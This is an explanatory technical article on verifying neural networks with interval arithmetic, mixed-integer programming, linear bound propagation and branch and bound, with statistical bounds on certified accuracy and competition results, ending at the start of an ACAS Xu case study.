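# Verifying Neural Networks over Input Distributions with Interval Analysis and Mixed-Integer Programming

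## How interval arithmetic and mixed-integer programming verify a network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs, including untested ones. Developers ordinarily test a network by running it on held-out examples and counting the errors, which measures its performance on those examples. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds at every point of the region or to find a point where it fails. The region is usually tiny, typically a single test image together with every image that differs from it by at most a barely visible amount in each pixel.

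A network in use receives new inputs, and most of them may fall outside any verified neighbourhood. Researchers have therefore extended the standard tools, which check that a condition holds for every input in a region, to put a lower bound on the probability that it holds when inputs come from a given distribution. Much of that work is based on interval arithmetic and mixed-integer programming, both of which are simple enough to do by hand on a small network.

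### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer maps its input vector x to f(Ax + b). In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), though the last layer usually has no activation function. The number z that enters a neuron's ReLU is called its pre-activation. The neuron is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

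Two tiny networks in Bollig's notes show why a proof is useful. One computes the maximum of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The other has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the maximum. But three good answers, or even three million, do not rule out a pair of numbers for which the answer is far off. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

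*Verification of Deep Learning Models*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Yang and Rinard, uses the terms of ordinary program verification to describe the property to prove. A precondition describes the inputs, and a postcondition describes what the output must satisfy. The most common property is local robustness. Its precondition covers every input within a distance ε of a given sample, and its postcondition requires the network to give all of them the same class. A network can satisfy this property even if that class is wrong.

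Bunel and colleagues append extra layers to the network so that checking any combination of linear inequalities on the output reduces to checking whether the new output is positive everywhere in the region. Verification then means finding the minimum of the new output over that region. A positive minimum proves the property, and its size is the margin. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

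Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define the field's two standards for judging a verifier, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for every network in finite time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a complete verifier also resolves only a fraction of its queries under a time limit. With more time, a complete verifier can resolve the rest, whereas an incomplete one may still return "unknown".

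### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic starts from limits on the inputs and computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the end of each input's interval that makes the sum smallest, and the upper limit uses the other end. Yang and Rinard's example is y = −2x1 + 3x2 + 4x3, where each xi lies between li and ui. The lower limit of y is −2u1 + 3l2 + 4l3 and the upper limit is −2l1 + 3u2 + 4u3.

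For a whole layer, let W⁺ hold the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and let W⁻ hold the negative ones. If the inputs to the layer lie between the vectors l and u, the pre-activations lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is then passed to the next layer. The computation needs only matrix operations, so it is fast even on large networks. It is also sound, because every possible value stays inside its interval.

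Take the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

on the unit square, where x1 and x2 both range from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons, with pre-activations z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for each. After the ReLUs both intervals are [0, 1], and their sum is [0, 2]. So interval arithmetic proves that f never exceeds 2.

The true range is [0, 1], since f is the distance between x1 and x2. The error comes from the last step. An output of 2 would require both neurons to reach 1 together, but z2 is always −z1, so whenever one neuron is active the other is off. Interval arithmetic misses this because it stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, not how neurons depend on one another. The intervals in the first layer were exact, and Tjeng and colleagues explain that this is always so because the network's inputs vary independently, which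 means the extreme combinations can occur. From the second layer on, the extreme combinations may not occur, so the intervals may be too wide.

The loss matters when the bound to be proved lies between the exact answer and the interval one. The running example in Bunel and colleagues is similar to f. Its output is −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. The true minimum is −4, so the property holds, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, which is too loose to prove it. The looseness grows in deeper networks because loose limits on one layer widen the limits on every layer after it.

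### The exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for such problems are decades old and very good. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLU, so the only difficulty is to write y = max(0, z) in a form that these solvers accept. Suppose interval arithmetic has already shown that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues introduce one variable a that must be 0 or 1 and impose

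y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a in {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the third constraint gives y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints allow no other values of y, so the encoding is exact, and a solver that maximises or minimises the network's output under them returns the true maximum or minimum.

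On the example network l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so there are two binary variables and four cases:

- a1 = 1 and a2 = 0: the output is x1 − x2, which lies between 0 and 1.
- a1 = 0 and a2 = 1: the output is x2 − x1, again between 0 and 1.
- a1 = a2 = 1: both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 must be at least zero, so x1 = x2 and the output is 0.
- a1 = a2 = 0: the same equality follows, and the output is again 0.

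The maximum is 1 and the range is [0, 1]. The constraints link both neurons to the same x1 and x2, a link that interval arithmetic discarded.

If n neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so verification depends on keeping n small. A neuron is always off if the upper limit u on z is at most 0, and always on if the lower limit l is at least 0. Such neurons are called stable and need no binary variable. Interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, can therefore reduce the work left for mixed-integer programming, which is exact but slow. Tjeng and colleagues begin with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs for tighter limits only where tighter limits could still show that a neuron is stable.

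One of their experiments is relevant to unseen inputs. It tested the local robustness of a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), with each pixel free to move by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they computed the limits for that neighbourhood alone, the solver averaged 0.08 seconds and about two cases per image. When they computed the limits for all possible images and restricted the input to the neighbourhood only afterwards, the averages rose to 56 seconds and about 650 cases. Small neighbourhoods make most neurons stable, and exact verification takes much longer when fewer neurons are stable.

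### Linear bound propagation

Between intervals and the exact encoding lies a compromise, which follows from the encoding itself. Let a take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only the two ends. Multiply y ≤ ua by −l, multiply y ≤ z − l(1 − a) by u, and add the results. The variable a cancels, leaving

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the straight line through the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Each neuron therefore has upper and lower bounds that are linear in its input, whereas interval arithmetic gives two constants.

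CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), is the standard method built on such lines. It starts at the output and replaces each neuron by one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the weight that multiplies it. It repeats this back through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. This gives two linear functions of the inputs, one that lies above the network's output everywhere in the region and one that lies below it. The extreme value of a linear function over a box has a simple formula, so the method needs no solver. CROWN also handles activation functions such as the sigmoid, which the ReLU encoding does not cover.

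In the example, the upper lines are (z1 + 1)/2 and (z2 + 1)/2. Their sum is 1 + (z1 + z2)/2, and since z1 + z2 = 0, the upper bound is exactly 1. This method preserves the dependence between the neurons because both lines can be written in terms of x1 and x2. If the two lower lines have the same slope α, the lower bound is 0, which is also exact.

The method does not always work so well. Consider g = ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1/2) on the same square. As x1 − x2 grows from 0 to 1, g rises to 1/2 and falls back to 0, so its maximum is 1/2. Interval arithmetic bounds it by 1. Linear bounds also give 1 if the second neuron's lower line has slope 0, and 3/4 with the best slope, 1/4. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes the general obstacle, known as the convex relaxation barrier. Bounds that treat each neuron separately have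 limited precision, however well one chooses the lines. Bounds that involve several neurons at once can overcome this limit but require more computation. Shmuel and Katz compute them for only a few selected neurons, and their modified version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the original.

### Hardness, and branch and bound

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance efficiently. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first solvers for networks of useful size, contained the original proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Strictly, the NP-hard problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists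 is the complementary problem, so *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states its result for one hidden layer and one output as coNP-hardness.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of networks that encode logical formulas. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the hidden layer evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can reach a certain output exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. A verifier that determines whether the network can reach that output has therefore solved a satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case. Individual instances can be easier, and four tools settled all 100 of these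 networks, which had up to 100 variables.

Branch and bound combines these methods. In Boetius and colleagues' version, the program starts with a list containing only the full input region. For each region it takes from the list, it computes lower and upper limits on a quantity that must be non-negative for the property to hold. If the lower limit is at least zero, the property holds throughout the region and the program drops it. If the upper limit is below zero, every point in the region is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the program splits the region and adds the parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds for the full input region. Smaller regions give tighter limits, so interval arithmetic, which is incomplete by itself, becomes part of a complete verifier when the program keeps halving the regions.

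To prove f ≤ 1 on the unit square with intervals alone, we can start with the whole square, which gives an upper limit of 2. Cutting it in half along x1 lowers the limit to 1.5 on each half. Cutting each half along x2 gives four small squares with an upper limit of exactly 1, which completes the proof after seven interval computations. Splitting on a neuron instead of an input proves the bound with one split. Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the second neuron is off and f = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. Where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and the same bound follows. One split is also enough for g, because splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 − 1/2 gives the maximum of 1/2 in both parts.

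Bunel and colleagues showed that earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this framework that differ in how they compute limits and what they split. A MIP solver also fits the framework, since it branches on the binary variables and solves a linear program at every node. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. An image has thousands, and halving one pixel's range hardly changes anything, so splitting on neurons works better for image networks.

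The order of the search also affects its speed. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first explore the parts of the tree where a counterexample looks most likely, and report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their method helps most when the property is false. None of these techniques removes the exponential worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a choice between accepting that worst case and using a polynomial-time relaxation that gives up completeness.

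### How large a network current verifiers handle

The 2026 competition is the best available measure. Its scored networks ranged from one that encodes a logical formula with about 100 parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and also uses the MIP encoding for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching. It proved 544 instances, which gives a rough idea of how much branching adds.

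A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which let only a single pixel vary. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties, even though each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Transformers contain products and exponentials that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. On 60 robustness queries for convolutional networks, chosen to include many slow ones, the winner settled 38. Unsettled queries like these lower a network's certified accuracy, which is the share of test samples that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust.

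The results also show that a tool can have bugs even when its method is sound on paper. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but that benchmark contains almost no false properties, so a program that always answered "holds" would score just as well. Most proofs also assume that the network computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so the two can disagree near a decision boundary. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring tools to output proofs that others can check, which would help with the bugs.

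### Four questions about a property

A user may ask any of four questions about untested inputs: whether the property holds near a given sample, whether it holds at every input of a domain, how likely it is to hold under random noise around a sample, and how likely it is to hold when inputs come from a model of the whole population. The answers differ for the example network and the property f ≤ 1/2.

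| Question | Region or distribution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near a sample | All inputs within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.3) in each coordinate | Holds |
| On a whole domain | The unit square | Fails, for instance at (1, 0) |
| Under noise around a sample | Uniform noise of up to 0.2 on each coordinate of (0.6, 0.3) | Probability 7/8 |
| In a population | x1 and x2 independent and uniform on [0, 1] | Probability 3/4 |

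Most competition benchmarks cover the neighbourhood of a sample or part of a domain. Ladner and colleagues single out safety certificates for control systems, where the property must hold at every state in the system's bounded range. Those systems have between two and six state variables. Images have far too many inputs to check directly in this way, but sometimes a few variables generate all the relevant images. Yang and Rinard describe a network that estimates a camera's position from a picture of a road. They divide the possible offsets and viewing angles into small tiles, enclose all the pictures from each tile in a box of pixel values, and bound the network's error on every box. The angle estimate is never off by more than 7.13 degrees for any picture the modelled camera can take, but this guarantee depends on the camera model being right.

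By themselves, interval arithmetic and mixed-integer programming can only be used to check whether a property holds for all inputs in a region, and neither returns a probability. For the noise example in the table, a verifier returns a valid counterexample such as (0.8, 0.1), where f = 0.7, but the 7/8 cannot be recovered from it. If a property holds throughout a region, it holds with probability 1 for every distribution confined to that region. A refutation, however, does not determine the probability. For example, the property f < 1 fails at exactly two points of the unit square, the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a complete verifier must refute it, yet a uniformly random input satisfies it with probability 1.

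To get a probability, one has to measure the set of inputs where the property holds, for instance by adding up the probabilities of the regions that branch and bound has settled. Boetius and colleagues note that this problem is #P-hard, even for uniform inputs, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, rather than finding one. The probability also depends on the input distribution. For example, f ≤ 1/2 holds with probability 1 if x1 and x2 are always within 1/2 of each other, but with probability 0 if all the inputs are near the corner (1, 0).

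## Certified accuracy on a test set: what a finite sample says about new inputs

Researchers usually report a network's robustness as certified accuracy, the fraction of test images at which they can prove local robustness. Computing it requires no mathematical description of the distribution the images come from. If the test images are independent draws from a population and nobody used them to tune the network, this fraction also estimates the certified accuracy on the rest of that population, with a margin of error that is easy to calculate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) object in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* that such proofs provide no guarantee for inputs outside the tested set, which is true of any particular new image.

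### MIPVerify's results on handwritten digits

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine, for every image in the MNIST test set, whether a network gives the true label throughout the image's neighbourhood. Their tool, MIPVerify, applies the exact mixed-integer encoding to each image in turn. Their main example was a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. The network misclassified 1.89% of the original images. MIPVerify found errors in the neighbourhoods of 4.38% of the images and proved the network robust on all the others, so the certified accuracy was 95.62%.

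Earlier tools had only placed this number between 4.11% and 5.82%. The lower bound came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient in search of an error, and the upper bound came from the best previous proof method. On 10,000 images, the attack missed 27 vulnerable ones and the older verifier failed to certify 144 robust ones. The full run took about ten hours on eight processors, or 3.5 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent computing limits for the neurons.

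| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Error on original images | Error found by PGD | Error according to MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Same architecture, retrained | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Same architecture, retrained | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Same architecture, retrained | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% |
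| CIFAR-10, residual network | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

At a change of 0.4, the attack missed almost ten percentage points of vulnerable images. The last two rows give ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. The network trained on adversarial examples has the same architecture as the first one, but it had an average of 546 unstable neurons per neighbourhood, compared with 121 for the first, and verification took 136 seconds per image. The residual network has 107,496 ReLUs, the most that any complete verifier had handled at the time, but it classified little more than a quarter of the original images correctly.

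### From the sample to the population

Let X be a random image from the population and Y its label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, define a network's expected robustness as the probability that it gives the label Y at every point of X's neighbourhood. Certified accuracy can only underestimate this quantity, because a sound verifier certifies only images that meet this condition and may miss some of them.

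Let p be the probability that a random image from the population is classified correctly and certified. Each test image is then like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the certified accuracy k/n is the share of heads in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. The probability that k/n exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives

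p ≥ k/n − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test set. Suppose a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 images and we want 99.9% confidence, so δ = 0.001. The margin is √(6.908/20,000), or 1.86 percentage points, and p is at least 88.1%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 89.0%, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible value of p. For MIPVerify's first network, the same formula gives at least 93.7%.

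For at least 93.7% of new digits from the same source, the network correctly classifies the digit and every image that differs from it by at most 0.1 in each pixel. This result is probably sound, meaning it is correct except with a stated small probability, here one in a thousand, because it relies on random samples.

The two conditions are easy to break. Ten digits by the same writer, or ten frames of the same video, carry less information than ten independent draws. If developers compare several networks on the test set and keep the best, its score is partly luck. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) gives the standard correction, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) for M candidates. If the candidates are all possible settings of a network's weights, M is so large that the bound becomes useless, which is why the images have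 to be new to the network. Researchers have reused the MNIST test set for more than two decades, so nobody really knows M for a published MNIST network.

The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so faster verification helps mainly by making larger samples practical. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduces BaVerLy, which builds on MIPVerify and verifies several neighbourhoods together. BaVerLy groups images of the same class that activate similar sets of neurons, computes bounds for each neighbourhood separately up to a middle layer, and gives the solver one joint program for the remaining layers. If the solver finds no counterexample, every neighbourhood in the group is robust. Otherwise the solution identifies one suspect neighbourhood, which BaVerLy checks alone before continuing with the others. It also learns a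 suitable group size during the run.

On sets of 100 images from a single class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify. The largest speed-up was 4.1 times, on a network with only 500 ReLUs, where total time fell from 24 hours to 6. If enough images are available, a fourfold speed-up makes it possible to verify four times as many in the same computing time, which halves Hoeffding's margin. BaVerLy gives the same answers as MIPVerify because both are sound and complete.

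### Rare failures, single inputs and shift

A test set can also produce no failures. If the true failure rate is q, then n independent samples all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). This bound is below δ when q exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. So if all n samples pass, the failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ.

If all 10,000 test inputs pass, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99.9% confidence is 0.069%, or about one in 1,450. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at the same confidence takes about 6.9 million samples if none fail, and about 9.2 million if one fails. At 3.5 seconds per image, MIPVerify would take about 280 days to check 6.9 million images, and the test would require collecting and labeling 690 times as many digits as the MNIST test set contains. A tighter inequality would hardly help, because a network that fails on one in a million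 inputs has a 99% chance of passing a test of 10,000.

The bound also does not identify which new inputs will fail. To check a particular image, a user has to run the verifier on it, and Liu and colleagues propose doing so for every input a deployed network receives. On a network of about 100 neurons, a complete check took 11 seconds on average and an incomplete one less than a second. Even a successful proof shows only that the network's answer is stable near the new image, not that it is correct.

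They therefore treat an image as suspect when the largest radius that the verifier can prove for it is small, because misclassified images tend to have small radii. For one MNIST network, they rejected every image with a provable radius below 0.01. This removed 75% of the misclassified ordinary images, at least 95% of the adversarial examples from each of three attacks, and 3% of the correctly classified images. On a CIFAR-10 network, the radius hardly separated correctly classified images from the simplest attack's adversarial examples. The two stronger attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, which tends to leave the image just past a decision boundary, where the radius is small. An attacker who aimed for a larger radius might evade this check.

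The 93.7% estimate also does not carry over to a different population, such as digits from another scanner or another country. The only exception is a shift that changes each pixel of each image by no more than the verified amount, because the proofs already cover such changes.

### How well robustness carries over in practice

Certified accuracy at a single ε doesn't show how robust a network is at other values of ε. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, instead estimate a critical ε for each image, the largest perturbation at which a complete verifier still proves the classification correct. Among images that the network classified correctly without perturbation, the share with a critical ε above a given value is the certified accuracy at that value, so the distribution of critical ε gives certified accuracy at every ε. On the training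 images, one of their networks had a certified accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.012 and another had 93%, but at ε = 0.04 the first had 49% and the second 66%.

The study covered 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and first 100 test images for each and excluding misclassified ones. The search for each image's critical ε used a grid of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, with two verification queries running at a time and a one-hour limit per query. Of 2,301 searches, 61 ended with a looser value because the verifier ran out of time or memory. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, showed no significant difference between training and test images for any network. For 11 of the 12, it also did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve.

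Bosman and colleagues suggest that training images may therefore be enough to assess a network's robustness, and that a fitted curve could reduce the number of inputs that need verifying. Samples of about 100 images are too small to support much of this. With two groups of 100, the statistical test detects a difference only if the curves are about 19 percentage points apart somewhere, so it could miss a ten-point difference between training and test robustness. A curve that fits 100 images is also a poor predictor of the robustness of the weakest image in 10,000. For most of the adversarially trained networks in the same study, robustness did not follow a log-normal distribution, though these are the networks that people are most likely to want to certify.

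The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a margin for the whole distribution, whatever its shape, without a fitted curve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the curve from n samples lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the population's curve everywhere. For 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 1.95 points, slightly more than the 1.86 points for a single ε. For 100 images, it is 19.5 points.

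Each of these bounds applies to a single trained network. Retraining the same architecture can greatly change its certified accuracy, as Le and Cao (2026) found in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, stopped each one once it reached 99.4% accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points for certified accuracy and 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

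The random choice of images cannot explain such a spread, since with 100 images it produces a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The spread more likely arises because certified accuracy falls steeply in this range of ε. The average dropped from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001, so a slight difference between two networks' critical ε values produces a large difference in their certified accuracy at any fixed ε in this range. Some of the variation may also come from images that were robust but too hard to verify in five minutes.

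Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on robust training, the largest of which was 9.85 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. That may be too harsh, because they used ordinary training for their own networks, and the spread could be smaller under robust training. However, a research group cannot tell whether it is smaller from one seed per method.

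They also split the 100 images into halves and asked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%. On a set of photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify by whether they contained frost, it was as low as 31.1%. Le and Cao take this as a sign that a seed that does well on one sample may not do well on new data. The low correlation could also be noise, because at most settings the Mars networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, and sampling 50 images can add as much as 7 points of error.

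Choosing the best of ten seeds is legitimate as long as the calculation accounts for all ten. With M = 10 and 10,000 fresh images, Hoeffding's margin rises from 1.86 to 2.15 points. With 100 images, it is more than 21 points, so the choice provides little information to the user.

### Putting verified regions into the bound

So far, the proofs have only determined whether each sample counts as a success. Walker and Lomuscio ask whether the verified regions can also tighten a bound on the network's ordinary error rate. Such bounds are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. Suppose a verifier has shown that the network makes no errors in a region Δ, and that a random input falls in Δ with probability P. Errors can then come only from the remaining 1 − P of the inputs, so the error rate is at most 1 − P.

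Of n samples, about (1 − P)n fall outside Δ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those samples and multiplying the resulting margin by 1 − P gives √(1 − P) times the original margin. The margin therefore shrinks by 10% when P is 0.19 and by half when P is 0.75. Testing 23% more samples would also shrink the margin by 10%, and testing four times as many would halve it.

Walker and Lomuscio get more favourable numbers. In their example, with 100 samples and an observed error of 5%, a region with P = 0.045 shrinks the margin by 10% and one with P = 0.21 halves it. These figures look too favourable because the derivation excludes samples inside Δ from the observed average but still compares that average with the error rate over all inputs, which is lower than the rate outside Δ.

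Whichever calculation is used, the gain depends on P, which is tiny for images. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating P by drawing fresh samples and counting how many land in the verified region, but they did not try this on a real network. We can do so for MNIST using a measurement by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, who found that even the two most similar test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel. If a verifier certified a radius of 0.1 around 5,000 of the test images, none of the other 5,000 would therefore fall inside the verified region. The zero-failure bound, with hits in place of failures, then limits P to 0.14% at 99.9% confidence. A P that small would shrink the margin by less than a thousandth. Verified regions can cover a useful share of the population only when the network has few inputs or when the regions are much larger than the usual neighbourhoods.

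### A ceiling on certified accuracy

More samples narrow the margin of error around certified accuracy but cannot raise its true value, which may have a limit that no network can exceed. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the correct class is A below 1 and B above, a classifier that switches at 1 makes no errors. Certification at radius 0.1 also requires the classifier to give each input's correct class to every point within 0.1 of that input. When two inputs are on opposite sides of 1 and less than 0.2 apart, their neighbourhoods overlap, and no classifier can assign both classes to the overlap. At least a tenth of all inputs must therefore fail, so certified accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

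Zhang and Sun turn this observation into a general bound. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given population. It is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog. Requiring robustness spreads each class over the neighbourhoods of its members, so the classes overlap more and the lowest possible error rises. For CIFAR-10, they calculate an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best certified accuracy had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave less than five points to gain. However, the bound is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because nobody knows the true distribution of the photographs and the overlap between classes has to be estimated.

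A weaker requirement allows the network to be wrong on a small part of each neighbourhood. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives an upper limit on accuracy for this case too. This limit is higher than the one for the stricter requirement because it corresponds to a much smaller neighbourhood.

### Sampling as the baseline

If the aim is a probability rather than a proof for every point in a region, one can run the network on random inputs instead of using a verifier. The toolbox SAVER (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) does this for any input distribution that a computer can sample. The user specifies a safe set of outputs and a required probability, and the toolbox calculates how many samples are needed.

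It offers two methods. The first uses the DKW inequality to estimate the probability to within a chosen error. An error of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence takes 3,800,452 samples. The second, scenario optimisation, takes 12,510 samples to establish, at the same confidence, that the output is safe with probability at least 99.9%. This method measures how far each output lies outside the safe set, counting distances inside as negative, and moves the set's boundary by the largest distance found. If that distance is zero or negative, all the samples were safe and the guarantee applies to the original set. The second method needs far fewer samples because it only shows that the probability of failure is small, rather than estimating it. For a single adjustable boundary, the zero-failure bound reduces the number needed to 6,908.

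Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, use scenario optimisation to fit a more flexible region around the outputs. If the region has r adjustable parameters and should contain a new output with probability at least 1 − ε, then (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + r) samples are enough for confidence 1 − δ. For three parameters, a probability of 90% and a confidence of 99.999%, 291 samples are enough. The formula does not depend on the network's size, activation functions or number of inputs, though all of them affect how much computation exact verification needs.

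In both of SAVER's applied examples, the system failed its requirement. In the first, a classifier had to have a 99% probability of recognising one handwritten 7 under heavy pixel noise. The second used TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. With noise in the images, a simulated aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline had to have a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of it after taxiing for 100 metres. According to the DKW method, the 1-metre tolerance would have to grow by 0.9 metres for the aircraft to meet the requirement.

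A deterministic method therefore has to improve on sampling, either by removing the remaining chance δ that the bound is wrong or by bounding failures too rare to sample. Which failures are too rare depends on how long each sample takes. A small network with artificial noise can often process 6.9 million inputs in minutes, so sampling can bound a failure rate of one in a million. The 381 TaxiNet simulations took two hours, and at that speed 6.9 million would take about four years.

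## Aircraft collision avoidance: bounding the probability of an unsafe output

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and its neural networks are a standard benchmark for verifiers. Each network has only five inputs, so a program can divide the whole region covered by a safety requirement into small boxes and prove that many of them are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probabilities of these boxes give lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output. The true probability is guaranteed to lie within these bounds, whereas bounds from random samples contain it only with some probability.

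### The networks and property 2

The system has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for the instructions "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the instruction with the lowest score. A pair of numbers, such as 4,3, identifies each network.

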